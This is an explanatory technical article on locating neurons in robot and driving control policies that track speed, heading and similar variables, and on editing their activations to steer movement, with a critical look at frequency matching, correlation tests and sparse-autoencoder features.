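# Finding neurons that track speed and heading in control policies, and steering behaviour by editing them

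## Control policies, their neurons and the movements they produce

A control policy is a trained neural network that maps what a robot or vehicle observes at each time step to its next action. Such networks make four-legged robots walk over rough ground, keep humanoids upright and drive simulated cars. Each hidden unit, or neuron, outputs one number per time step. In many policies, some of these numbers rise and fall with a physical quantity such as the robot's speed, heading or body height. Researchers can identify these neurons and change their outputs while the robot is moving. Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) did this in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* with a simulated two-legged robot that had learned only to move forward, and got it to crouch, jump and do a backflip. The backflip is weaker evidence than it appears that neurons found this way control speed or heading in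 ordinary walking.

### A walking robot and its network

*Ant*, a simulated robot from Gymnasium, a widely used library of practice tasks, has a torso and four legs with two hinged joints each. Every 0.05 seconds, its policy receives a list of numbers, 105 in the current version. Twenty-seven describe posture and motion: the torso's height and orientation, the eight joint angles, the torso's velocity along three axes and its rotation speed about them, and the speeds of the eight joints. The other 78 are contact forces, which the previous version leaves out by default. The policy then outputs eight numbers between −1 and 1, one torque for each joint.

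Between input and output, the Ant policy in the Policy Dissection experiments has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. With $o_t$ for the observation at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the action, the calculation is

$$h^1_t = \tanh(W_1 o_t + b_1), \quad h^2_t = \tanh(W_2 h^1_t + b_2), \quad a_t = W_3 h^2_t + b_3,$$

followed by a step that keeps the torques within their limits. The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are the network's weights, just under 100,000 numbers for an input of 105. They stay fixed once training ends. Each entry of $h^1_t$ or $h^2_t$ is the activation of one neuron at that step, and because the tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, no activation leaves that range by itself.

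Reinforcement learning sets the weights. Nobody supplies the correct torques. Instead the simulator hands out a reward at every step, which for the Ant is

$$r_t = 1 + v_x - 0.5\,\lVert a_t\rVert^2 - 0.0005\,\lVert F_t\rVert^2.$$

The robot earns one point for keeping its torso between 0.2 and 1 metre high, plus its forward speed $v_x$ in metres per second. It loses points for large torques and for hard contacts $F_t$. The robot learns to walk over many repetitions, in which the training algorithm runs the policy with some randomness in its actions, checks which actions led to more total reward than expected, and shifts the weights to make those actions more likely.

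Policies that move from simulation to real robots are still usually trained with proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm from 2017 that *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes as the de facto standard. The big gain has come from running thousands of simulated robots in parallel. The networks are still small. The policy in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) drives the 12 joints of a real four-legged Unitree Go1 and acts every 0.02 seconds. It has three layers of 512, 256 and 128 neurons, few enough for a researcher to log every one.

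No term in the reward refers to individual neurons. If the fortieth neuron of the second layer comes to track the robot's speed, no engineer assigned it that role, and we can discover it only by measurement.

### What a recording looks like

A kinematic variable is a measured quantity of movement, such as speed or body height. Heading is the direction the body faces, yaw rate is how fast that direction changes, and pitch is how far the nose tips up or down.

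A researcher runs the trained policy and records the activation of every neuron and the value of every kinematic variable at each time step. A full Ant episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds, and produces 512 neuron curves of 1,000 points each, plus one curve for each variable. Li and colleagues used five such episodes per policy. Neurons and variables must be recorded in the same run to check whether they change together.

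Many of these curves are rhythmic because legged walking repeats a stance phase, in which the foot carries weight, and a swing phase, in which it travels forward. In *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026) set out to recover such phases from the movements of trained policies for the Ant and two other simulated walkers by grouping similar moments. Joint angles tend to cycle with each stride, while heading may drift over several seconds. Li and colleagues saw the same mixture of fast and slow patterns in the neurons, which gave them the idea of matching neurons to variables by frequency.

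### The closed loop

An image classifier takes in a photograph and outputs a label, which has no effect on the next photograph. A researcher can therefore alter a neuron, feed in the same photograph again, and attribute any change in the label to the alteration.

A control policy works in a closed loop, where each action changes the next observation. If someone raises the activation of one neuron in the Ant's second layer at step 100, the torques change at once. Over the next 0.05 seconds, the legs push differently and the torso tips a little. The observation at step 101 is therefore different, and every neuron in the network may have a different activation, including first-layer neurons upstream of the edit. Twenty steps later, after one second of walking, the robot may be in a posture that the unedited run never reached, and the two runs can no longer be compared on the same input.

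Neuroscientists face this difficulty when they study animals. *Closed-Loop Neuroscience and Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation* describes a closed-loop experiment as one in which the brain's output affects its future input, which can't happen in the usual laboratory set-up because the stimuli are fixed in advance. *Context-dependence of deterministic and nondeterministic contributions to closed-loop steering control* adds that many conclusions from experiments that isolate sensing or movement may not hold when each affects the other.

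The feedback loop between a policy and the body it controls makes it hard to tell whether a neuron that tracks speed helps to set the speed or passes along the torso's velocity from the network's inputs. The loop also makes the size of an edit a poor guide to the size of its effect, because the policy can correct for the edit. For example, if an edit tilts the body, the tilt shows up in the next observation, and a policy trained to stay upright may correct it.

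Sometimes the loop magnifies a tiny error instead. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenVLA, a large model that takes images and a written instruction and outputs the movements of a robot arm. They replaced the activations at one layer with a second network's close reconstruction of them. At layer 16 the reconstruction kept 99.9% of the variance, but the share of simulated tasks that the model completed fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA picks each part of an action from 256 discrete steps, and Jin and colleagues attributed the collapse to small errors that shifted the choice and then compounded. The arm typically came to a near standstill, and a stationary arm produces no new observation that might get it moving again. The same kind of replacement in another model, π0.5, which outputs continuous movements,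 left success above 95% at every layer they tried. The quality of the reconstruction would not have predicted this difference, so finding it required running the robot many times, which is slow and expensive.

### Kinds of edit

Researchers change a neuron's activation in four main ways. In the table, $z$ is the activation the network computes and $c$ is a number the researcher chooses.

| Edit | New activation | What is left of the neuron's own signal |
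|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | $c$ | Nothing |
| Silencing | 0, or the neuron's average | Nothing |
| Scaling | $c \times z$ | Its timing, with larger or smaller swings |
| Adding | $z + c$ | All of it, shifted up or down |

All four leave the weights unchanged. The edit acts while the policy runs, and the original policy returns when the edit ends. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a person presses a key to overwrite the chosen neurons, and the overwriting ends after a set time or when the person presses another key.

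Overwriting, silencing and scaling a neuron have different effects. Overwriting sets the activation to a constant, so the neuron no longer responds to its inputs. It can also set a tanh neuron to 3 or −5, values that the later layers never received in training. Silencing is a special case of overwriting in which the constant is meant to carry no information. For a neuron that usually sits near 0.8, setting it to zero is a large change, whereas holding it at its average is not. Jin and colleagues use scaling, which multiplies the activation by a factor that removes the signal at 0, weakens it between 0 and 1, and amplifies it above 1. The change is proportional to the current activation, so a signal close to zero barely changes, whatever the factor.

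Edits to language models commonly add to the activations, usually across a whole layer at once. The standard formula, given in *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026), subtracts the average activations over examples of the unwanted behaviour from the average over examples of the wanted behaviour, then adds a multiple of the difference to the layer as the model runs. In *AxBench* (2025), fixing a feature at a chosen value steered a language model's text worse, on average, than adding the feature's direction. This may not hold for robots, but it is a reason to check which edit each study used before comparing their results.

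### Three claims about a neuron

When people say that a neuron "encodes" or "controls" speed, they may mean any of three things. The neuron may *track* speed, meaning its activation varies with speed. It may be *needed for* speed, meaning behaviour suffers without it. Or it *can drive* speed, meaning that changing the neuron changes the speed.

A part of a car can track speed, be needed for speed, or be able to change speed without doing all three. The speedometer tracks speed almost perfectly, but pushing its needle to 120 does not make the car go faster, and unplugging it does not affect the engine. The wheel bolts are needed for speed, but they do not vary with it, and tightening them does not increase it. The accelerator pedal can change speed, but with cruise control engaged the car holds its pace without anyone touching the pedal.

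Recordings can support only the claim that a neuron tracks a variable. Testing whether a behaviour needs the neuron requires silencing it, and testing whether the neuron can steer behaviour requires overwriting, scaling or adding to its activity. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* draws the same distinction in brain research. Experiments that switch a region off test whether a behaviour can do without it, while experiments that stimulate the region test whether activity there can shape the behaviour. Even neurons that track a variable equally strongly may contribute differently to behaviour. *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* reports stimulating only those sites in a visual area that responded strongly to the direction of motion. The sites still contributed unequally to judgements of direction, depending on their tuning to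 a second property of the stimulus that was irrelevant to the task.

### Precedents in monkeys and flies

An experiment on monkeys inspired Policy Dissection. In *Complex Movements Evoked by Microstimulation of Precentral Cortex*, Graziano, Taylor and Moore (2002) passed a small current through an electrode in the motor areas of two monkeys. Earlier researchers had mostly used pulses of under 50 milliseconds and seen muscles twitch. Graziano's group kept the current on for 500 milliseconds, about as long as a monkey takes to reach for something, and this produced whole movements. At one site the hand closed into a grip, turned towards the face and moved to the mouth, which opened. The hand reached the same place wherever it had started. At another site the current excited the biceps when the arm was straight and the triceps when it was bent, bringing the elbow towards the same final angle.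 The group found a repeatable final posture at 279 of 324 sites. This is good evidence that activity at a site can drive a movement, but weaker evidence about what the site does in ordinary life. When an obstacle blocked its path, the hand ran into it and kept pressing. The current also activates neurons connected to those at the electrode, and critics objected that strong currents spread. The researchers urged caution too, because no brain produces such a signal naturally.

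Experimenters have tested all three claims on a single type of neuron in the fruit fly. DNa02 is a descending neuron, one that carries signals from the brain to the nerve cord that moves the legs, and the fly has one on each side. Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, recorded both at once in four flies walking on a floating ball. The speed of turning rose almost linearly with the difference between the right and left firing rates, so the pair tracks turning very well. When light activated the neuron on one side only, the flies turned towards that side, though the average effect was small. Silencing both neurons left the speed of rotation unchanged. Rayshubskiy and colleagues suggest that other steering neurons make up for the loss, and later work has identified at least eight more types. Yang, Brezovec and colleagues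 (2024), in *Fine-grained descending control of steering in walking Drosophila*, showed that different descending neurons produce different leg movements within a turn, with one type lengthening the strides on the outside and another weakening those on the inside. When another group destroyed DNa02 on both sides, flies still turned to correct an error in their sense of direction, but more slowly, so this kind of turn depends at least partly on DNa02.

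## Matching neurons to movements by frequency

Graziano's group stimulated the monkeys' motor areas site by site. A policy like the Ant's has 512 neurons that could be stimulated, and Li and colleagues use recordings to choose among them. For each kinematic variable, they select the one neuron whose mixture of fast and slow fluctuations most resembles the variable's own, and they call it the variable's motor primitive.

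By Li and colleagues' definition, a motor primitive can drive its variable, but they search only for neurons that track it. To connect the two, they hypothesize that, for each variable, "the unit with minimal frequency discrepancy is the motor primitive". They also assume that every variable has a motor primitive.

### From recordings to spectrograms

The search starts from the curves of the five recorded episodes. To compare their rhythms, Li and colleagues put every curve $x$ through a short-time Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the curve oscillates at each frequency during a short stretch of time:

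$$\mathrm{STFT}(d,\omega \mid x) = \sum_t x_t\, W(t-d)\, e^{-j\omega t}$$

Here $d$ is the time step at the centre of the stretch and $\omega$ is the frequency. The window function $W$ multiplies 64 steps of the curve by weights that rise smoothly from zero to one and fall back again, and it removes everything outside those steps. Li and colleagues used the Blackman window, a standard shape, because an abrupt cut would add frequencies that the curve does not contain. The last factor, in which $j$ is the square root of −1, is a complex number that rotates at frequency $\omega$. The products add up if the curve oscillates at that frequency and mostly cancel if it doesn't.

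The sum is a complex number. Its length gives the strength of the oscillation, and its angle gives the phase, which is how far the oscillation is through its cycle. The window then moves forward 16 steps and the calculation repeats. A 1,000-step episode yields 59 windows with 33 frequencies in each. A single transform of the whole episode would separate frequencies more finely but would not show when each occurred.

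Squaring the length gives the spectrogram:

$$\mathrm{SG}(d,\omega \mid x) = |\mathrm{STFT}(d,\omega \mid x)|^2$$

This step discards phase, so two curves that swing equally far at the same frequency have the same spectrogram, even if one peaks while the other is crossing zero. Li and colleagues do this deliberately so that a delay between two curves does not count as a mismatch. A neuron that causes a movement need not peak at the same moment as the movement, because the body takes time to respond to the torques.

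The frequency discrepancy between a neuron $z$ and a variable $s$ adds up the differences between their spectrograms:

$$\mathrm{Dis}(z,s) = \sum_d \sum_\omega \lVert \mathrm{SG}(d,\omega \mid z) - \mathrm{SG}(d,\omega \mid s) \rVert_2$$

Each spectrogram entry is a single number, so the norm inside the sum is just the size of the difference, without its sign. A full episode contributes 59 × 33 = 1,947 such differences. Li and colleagues average the total over the $N = 5$ episodes and keep the neuron with the lowest average:

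$$m = \underset{z}{\mathrm{argmin}}\ \frac{1}{N} \sum_N \mathrm{Dis}(z,s)$$

A score of zero means identical spectrograms. There is no upper limit, and no score so high that the method rejects the winner.

### The sign of the edit

Knowing which neuron to overwrite does not tell a researcher whether to push it up or down. A neuron that swings exactly opposite to speed has the same spectrogram as one that swings with it. Li and colleagues therefore bring the phase back at this point. They choose one frequency $\omega^*$, subtract the variable's phase from the neuron's in every window, and average the differences over all $D$ windows of all $N$ episodes:

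$$\omega^* = \underset{\omega}{\mathrm{argmax}} \sum_d \lVert \mathrm{SG}(d,\omega \mid m) - \mathrm{SG}(d,\omega \mid s) \rVert_2$$

$$p = \frac{1}{DN} \sum_d \sum_N \left[ \Phi(\mathrm{STFT}(d,\omega^* \mid m)) - \Phi(\mathrm{STFT}(d,\omega^* \mid s)) \right]$$

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{|2p|}{\pi}, \qquad v = c\,\rho$$

The function $\Phi$ extracts the phase in radians, and $v$ is the value that overwrites the neuron. If the two curves rise and fall together, $p$ is zero and $\rho$ is 1, so a positive value should increase the variable. If they move in opposite directions, $p$ is $\pi$ and $\rho$ is −1, so a negative value should increase it. A delay of an eighth of a cycle gives a $\rho$ of 0.5, and a delay of a quarter cycle gives a $\rho$ of zero. One neuron can control both directions. In the driving task, for example, increasing the distance to the left edge of the road reduces the distance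 to the right edge. Because tanh is also symmetric about zero, Li and colleagues use opposite values of a single neuron to change lanes either way.

Li and colleagues call $\omega^*$ the predominant frequency, which normally means the frequency at which a signal oscillates most strongly. But the formula in the conference paper finds the frequency at which the two spectrograms *differ* most, which is the worst place to compare phases for a well-matched pair. Suppose the variable and the neuron both oscillate with an amplitude of 0.5 at 2 Hz (two cycles per second), and the neuron also has a small ripple at 6 Hz that the variable lacks. The spectrograms agree at 2 Hz and differ at 6 Hz, so the formula selects 6 Hz, where the variable does not oscillate and its phase is noise. The obvious fix is to use the variable's own strongest frequency. The released code, metadriverse's *Policy Dissection*,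 includes two example scripts, which dissect a driving policy and a policy for a four-legged robot called ANYmal. The frequency these scripts use matters more for the experiments than the printed formula does.

The formulas also changed between versions of the paper, which Li and colleagues revised five times between May 2022 and March 2023. *Human-AI Shared Control via Frequency-based Policy Dissection* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2022), a version with a slightly longer title, divides the constant $c$ by $\rho$, whereas the conference paper multiplies $c$ by $\rho$. This changes the size of the edit but not its sign. For a neuron with $\rho = 0.1$, multiplying gives an edit of $0.1c$ and dividing gives $10c$. Multiplying makes more sense if a low $\rho$ means that the direction is uncertain.

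In practice, Li and colleagues usually set the size $c$ by hand, trying several values and watching what the agent does. A student project on the website of the UCLA RL Course (2022) reproduces the released settings for the driving policy, which all apply to neurons in the first hidden layer. They set neuron 1 to −8.5 for a left lane change and to 7 for a right one, and neuron 249 to −20 for braking. All three values are far outside a tanh neuron's normal range. A single constant multiplied by $\rho$ would give equal and opposite values for the two lane changes, so −8.5 and 7 must come from tuning. Anyone who tunes the size while watching the car will also notice at once if the sign is wrong, so the success of the released settings in steering the car is weak evidence that the sign rule works.

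### Two neurons at one frequency

Frequency matching can give very different results from ordinary correlation, which compares two curves step by step. Suppose a robot's forward speed oscillates around its average with an amplitude of 0.5 metres per second at 2 Hz. Neuron A oscillates at the same frequency with an amplitude of 0.5, but lags the speed by a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees). Neuron B has an amplitude of 0.9 and oscillates exactly in time with the speed. Ignoring a constant factor shared by all the curves, the spectrogram entry at 2 Hz is the amplitude squared, which is 0.25 for both the speed and neuron A, and 0.81 for neuron B.

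| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Lag behind speed | 90° | 0° |
| Frequency discrepancy | 0 | 0.56 |
| Correlation with speed | 0 | 1 |
| Sign coefficient $\rho$ | 0 | 1 |

Frequency matching selects A, whereas correlation selects B. A is a perfect frequency match, but the sign rule does not work for it. The conference formula gives an edit of zero for any constant, and the version that divides by $\rho$ gives no finite value.

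A might still be the better neuron to push. Li and colleagues model the effect of an edit as a rate of change, so overwriting a speed neuron amounts to applying an acceleration. In any regular oscillation, acceleration peaks a quarter of a cycle before speed. A neuron that set the acceleration would therefore be 90 degrees ahead of the speed, and the rule would give it a drive of zero too, because the formula treats leads and lags alike. This assumes that the transform is applied to the speed itself. Li and colleagues define the variable's curve as its measured values, but they describe it as the *change* of the variable when they introduce the transform. If the curve for speed holds step-to-step changes, a neuron that sets the acceleration scores 1 and a neuron that follows the speed scores zero. Under either definition, the rule gives zero to neurons a quarter of a cycle away from the curve,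 and delays of that size are common in moving bodies.

### Slow changes in short windows

The length of the window in seconds depends on how often the policy acts. *From Data-Fitting to Discovery* (Rush, Jayaram and Humbert, 2023) recorded a simulated ANYmal at 50 steps per second. At that rate, a 64-step window lasts 1.28 seconds, a new one starts every 0.32 seconds, and the transform's frequency bins are 0.78 Hz apart. The robot's stride rate varied from 1 to 2.5 Hz with its walking speed, so that range covers about two bins.

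The Blackman window makes nearby frequencies even harder to tell apart. Because its weights fade towards both ends, the middle half-second of each window counts most. A pure oscillation at the centre of one bin also puts about 35% as much power into each neighbouring bin, and about 1% into the bins beyond those. In return, the window suppresses false frequencies further away. The Ant's frequencies are easier to tell apart because, at 20 steps per second, its windows last 3.2 seconds and its bins are 0.31 Hz apart.

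Speed and heading often change more slowly than the first frequency bin above zero, which is about 0.78 Hz for a 1.28-second window. If a robot drifts left and back to the right over five seconds, its heading oscillates at 0.2 Hz. One window covers about a quarter of that cycle, which looks much like a steady level with a slope. The drift still shows up as changes in the zero-frequency bin's power from one window to the next. But power is a squared quantity, so a heading of 0.3 radians to the left counts the same as 0.3 radians to the right. A neuron that responds to any departure from straight ahead can therefore match as well as one that distinguishes left from right.

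The sign rule has a separate problem with slow variables. At zero frequency, the transform is a real number, so its phase is either 0 or 180 degrees. If a neuron is always negative when the heading is positive and positive when the heading is negative, the phase difference is +180 degrees in half of the windows and −180 degrees in the other half. These are the same angle, but the formula averages them as plain numbers and gets zero, so $\rho = 1$ when it should be −1. Averaging the angles as directions on a circle would avoid the error.

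Rush and colleagues found information about speed in the average level of cell activity, the part of the signal that is hardest to measure with short windows. Their policy contains a recurrent layer, which carries information from one time step to the next. They commanded the robot to walk at seven speeds from 0.8 to 2 metres per second and averaged each cell's activity over the stride. A weighted combination of these averages was enough to separate the seven speeds. This shows that a network can hold information about speed in a level that stays nearly constant while the speed does. It does not show that averages are the only carrier of speed, because Rush and colleagues deliberately looked for a combination that separated the speeds, and the loops that the activity traced also grew larger as the robot walked faster.

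### Metres per second or kilometres per hour

The published formulas take the difference between a neuron's activation and a speed without first putting them on a common scale, even though the activation has no unit and the speed's value depends on which unit is used.

Changing the unit of measurement can change which neuron the search selects, even if the robot and the network stay the same. In kilometres per hour, the speed in the two-neuron example swings by 1.8 instead of 0.5, and its spectrogram entry grows from 0.25 to 3.24. The discrepancy is now 2.99 for neuron A and 2.43 for neuron B, so the search selects B.

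The extreme case is worse. Suppose that the variable has more power than every neuron in every window and at every frequency. Each difference is then the variable's power minus the neuron's, and the discrepancy is

$$\mathrm{Dis}(z,s) = \sum_{d,\omega} \mathrm{SG}(d,\omega \mid s) - \sum_{d,\omega} \mathrm{SG}(d,\omega \mid z).$$

The variable's total is the same for every neuron, so the neuron with the most total power gets the lowest score, regardless of when or how fast its activity swings. If the variable's values are tiny instead, the neuron with the least total power gets the lowest score. In either case, the search ranks neurons by total power, and the variable doesn't affect their order.

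A steady average causes a similar problem. If a robot walks at 1 metre per second with a ripple of 0.1, the steady part of its speed has 400 times the power of the ripple. A neuron that stays close to 1 throughout the episode would match this speed almost perfectly without tracking anything.

Subtracting each curve's average and dividing by its typical swing would fix both problems. If the example scripts in the code from metadriverse do this before the transform, the objection applies only to people who implement the method from the paper, not to the experiments. But scaling also gives neurons A and B the same amplitude, so both now match the speed perfectly. Since the search already discards phase, removing amplitude differences leaves only the frequencies and their changes over time to distinguish neurons.

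### One stride, many neurons

In a walking robot, frequency often separates very little. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, studied HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane and whose policy has as many neurons as the Ant's. They recorded five episodes of 1,000 steps and sorted the moments into ten groups by the robot's posture and motion. The robot passed through these groups in a regular order: in the air, down on the front leg, rear leg pulled in, body leaning back, and up again. From the sixth group, it either went straight back to the first or, almost as often, passed through the remaining four. The counts of these transitions imply about eight steps per cycle, so a 64-step window would hold about eight cycles.

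Yasui and colleagues grouped the robot's states and did not examine its neurons. But in a network without memory, each neuron's activation is a fixed function of the current observation. If the observations repeat with every stride, the activations must repeat too, so each neuron either stays constant or oscillates at the stride frequency or a multiple of it.

Most of the variables also repeat with the stride, including the thigh angles, the pitch of the body and the ripple in forward speed. Frequency can still separate some of them. In a symmetric walk the body rises and falls twice per stride while each leg swings once, so a neuron for body height may have a different main frequency from a neuron for one knee. Neurons and variables that share the same frequencies differ mainly in timing, which the search discards, so it may select a neuron that tracks the left knee as the motor primitive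 for pitch. The formula also allows the search to select the same neuron for several variables.

How serious this is depends on the robot. In their later study of three simulated walkers, Yasui and colleagues compressed the motion to two dimensions and measured how consistently it circled in one direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages were 0.76 for HalfCheetah, 0.67 for the Ant and 0.48 for the two-legged Walker2D. A less regular gait has more variation for a spectrogram to pick up. Its irregularities occur at particular times, and a neuron's activity must show them at the same times to score well.

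Networks with memory show the same rhythm. In the ANYmal policy that Rush and colleagues studied, the activity of the recurrent layer traced a smooth loop with every stride. After they suddenly pushed the robot, the activity returned to its loop within one or two strides. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports similar loops in recurrent policies, and finds that their geometry closely matches that of the behaviour, including the agent's direction of travel. These results describe whole populations of neurons, and they give little reason to expect a separate neuron for each variable.

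A car has no stride, so its policy avoids the problem of a shared rhythm. But a car's speed and lane position change slowly, so the limits of the short window matter more.

### The best of 512

The search always returns a neuron, even for a variable that no neuron tracks. It picks the neuron with the lowest discrepancy among hundreds, and that discrepancy tends to be low by chance. If an unrelated neuron has a 1% chance of matching a variable closely enough to look convincing, about five out of 512 independent neurons will match, and the chance of at least one match is over 99%. Neurons in a real network are not independent, so the effective number of attempts is smaller, but chance still biases the lowest discrepancy downward.

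Using five episodes helps rule out matches that occur by accident in only one of them, but a neuron could still match a variable in all five just because both follow the robot's stride. A better check would compare each neuron with the same variable from a different episode, in which the robot has the same gait but stumbles and turns at different times. If the lowest discrepancy barely rises, the search has found the gait and not a link to that variable. Running the search on a network with random weights would give another useful baseline. Reporting the gap between the best and second-best neurons would also help, because a near tie would make the choice between them arbitrary.

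In simulation, researchers could also skip the search and test every neuron. Overwriting each of 512 neurons with one high and one low value, for five episodes per value, takes 5,120 episodes. Rush and colleagues note that their simulator can run hundreds to thousands of copies of a policy at once, so this would be easy to do. Testing every neuron would directly measure what each one can drive and show whether the neuron with the lowest discrepancy is any better than its neighbours. On a physical robot, these tests would be slow and risk many falls, so searching recordings makes more sense there.

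### What happens during training

Before overwriting any neuron, Li and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that the matches are meaningful. They used proximal policy optimisation to train a policy in MetaDrive, a simulator in which the policy drives a car through traffic to a destination. They dissected the policy and found one neuron that matched speed and another that matched the distance to the side of the road. They then plotted how each neuron's discrepancy had changed over the training run.

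Between about epochs 20 and 30 of training, the speed neuron's discrepancy fell quickly and the share of successful drives rose quickly. The side-distance neuron's discrepancy fell along with the share of drives that ended off the road. Li and colleagues concluded that the important motor primitives emerge during training, as neurons specialise in controlling particular variables.

The timing is suggestive, and it fits their account better than a discrepancy that was low from the start. But they picked these neurons because their discrepancies were the lowest at the end of training, and neurons picked this way would probably show some decline whatever they do. Curves for the other neurons would show whether these two stood out during training or whether most of the network changed at the same time.

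The car's speed curve also changes as the policy learns, because a policy that brakes erratically and runs off the road produces a different curve from one that drives smoothly to its destination. The discrepancy compares the neuron with that curve, so it can fall because the driving has changed, even if the neuron's weights have barely changed. Better driving would then cause the lower discrepancy rather than result from it. The policy also receives the car's speed as an input, and a neuron could come to follow that input more closely without influencing the throttle.

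Overwriting the neurons made the car brake and change lanes, which shows that they can influence its movements in the finished policy. It doesn't show whether their specialisation caused the jump in success. To test that, a researcher could retrain the policy from the same starting weights, hold the future speed neuron constant from the first epoch, and see whether success still climbs around epoch 20.

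## Matching neurons to movements by correlation, probes and logical rules

Frequency matching ignores when a neuron and a variable peak, and its choice of neuron can change with the unit of measurement. Pearson correlation keeps the timing and cancels the units. For an activation $z_t$ and a variable $s_t$ with averages $\bar z$ and $\bar s$, it is

$$\rho(z,s) = \frac{\sum_t (z_t-\bar z)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (z_t-\bar z)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

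The correlation is 1 if the two curves rise and fall in exact proportion, and −1 if one falls in proportion as the other rises. It measures only straight-line relationships, so if a neuron's activation grows as the robot turns either left or right from straight ahead, its correlation with heading can be zero.

A policy can also work well without strong correlations in single neurons. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) correlated every neuron's activity with the policy's action in agents that balance or swing up a pole. They then silenced groups of neurons and compared the new correlations with the reward the agent still earned. On the two tasks with a moving cart, the most successful agents had correlations that differed little from neuron to neuron. On the task with a fixed pendulum, higher and more varied correlations went with higher reward.

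### Time lags

A neuron that affects speed may peak before the speed does, and even a short lead sharply lowers the correlation between them. The Ant runs at 20 steps per second, so one cycle of a 2 Hz oscillation lasts ten steps. If a neuron and the speed both oscillate at 2 Hz and the neuron peaks one step early, their correlation is 0.81. With a lead of two steps it is 0.31, and with three steps, or 0.15 seconds, the sign reverses and it is −0.31.

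Researchers can shift one curve by $k$ steps and recalculate the correlation, which gives the cross-correlation at lag $k$. But in a steady gait, any neuron that oscillates at the variable's frequency will have a correlation close to 1 or −1 at some lag, so picking the best lag for each neuron has the same main weakness as frequency matching. The best lag also doesn't show which curve changed first, because in a ten-step cycle a lead of two steps looks the same as a delay of eight. Lags are more informative around irregular events such as stumbles and turns.

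### A thousand steps are not a thousand samples

With 1,000 independent samples, any correlation beyond about 0.06 passes the usual 5% test of significance. Time steps are not independent, though. A robot walking at 1 metre per second will have nearly the same speed 0.05 seconds later, so the next sample adds little information. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, review several corrections, including one from 1935:

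$$\hat N = N\,\frac{1-r_z r_s}{1+r_z r_s}$$

Here $r_z$ and $r_s$ are the correlations of each curve with itself one step later, and $\hat N$ is the equivalent number of independent samples. If both correlations are 0.95, 1,000 steps are equivalent to about 51 independent samples, and the correlation between the two curves must exceed 0.28 to pass the test. If both are 0.99, the same steps are equivalent to about ten samples, and the correlation must exceed 0.63.

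This formula assumes that a curve's resemblance to its own past fades steadily. Walking violates the assumption because the joints return to similar angles with every stride. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* describes a version of the formula that uses the resemblance at every lag. But any correction can do little when the gait is perfectly regular. If two curves oscillate at the same frequency and their phases are unrelated, their correlation is beyond ±0.7 in half of cases, however long the recording.

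Neuroscientists have measured how often the uncorrected test gives false positives. Afyouni and colleagues correlated the activity of one brain region with 114 regions in a *different* person's brain. About six correlations should have been significant by chance, but 40 were, and their correction reduced the number to three. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random and tested whether they tracked the expected reward of an action in an unrelated task. The standard test classified 42% of them as tracking it, although the rate expected by chance was under 10%. The same test detected 42% of the neurons they had built to track expected reward, so researchers could not use a positive result to tell the two groups apart.

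Speed, heading and the activations that depend on them can drift just as slowly. A safer test compares the observed correlation with correlations between signals that cannot be related. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* reports using such comparisons for variables including the speed at which an animal turns a wheel. For a control policy, comparing each neuron's activations with the speed or heading from a different episode would work, as it does for frequency matching.

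### Sparse features and a score for stability

Another safeguard is to check whether a correlation holds across separate parts of the data. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* for a policy that flies eight simulated quadrotors around obstacles to their goals. They recorded 30 activations per drone at the point where the network combines information about the drone, its neighbours and nearby obstacles.

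A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, such as the drone's speed and a nearby obstacle. Das and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as features, few of which are active at once. An encoder $E$ turns the 30 activations $x$ into features $\ell$, and a decoder turns the features back into activations:

$$\ell = E(x), \qquad \hat x = W\ell + b$$

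Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \ell\rVert_1.$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction $\hat x$, and the second penalises the total size of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Each feature has a column in $W$ that lists how much the feature contributes to each of the 30 neurons. A feature is thus a direction in activation space and may involve many neurons.

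When Das and colleagues put the reconstruction back into the policy without other edits, the share of drones that reached their goals safely fell only from 99.7% to 99.0%. The reconstruction kept nearly everything the policy needed for this task, unlike the one that brought OpenVLA to a standstill.

To find the features related to speed, they split the recorded flights into groups. They calculated the correlation $\rho_{j,s}$ between feature $j$ and a measure of movement in each split $s$, and scored the feature by

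$$S_j = \mathrm{mean}_s\,|\rho_{j,s}| - \mathrm{std}_s\,|\rho_{j,s}|.$$

Suppose there are three splits and two candidate features:

| | Correlations | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Feature 2 | 0.95, 0.20, 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The standard deviations in the table use a divisor of three. Dividing by two, as statisticians often do for small samples, gives scores of 0.70 and 0.27. Feature 2 has the highest single correlation, but its link to speed nearly disappears in one split. Feature 1 has the higher mean, and the adjustment widens its lead. The adjustment can also change the ranking. A feature with a correlation of 0.6 in every split would have a lower mean than Feature 2 but a much higher score.

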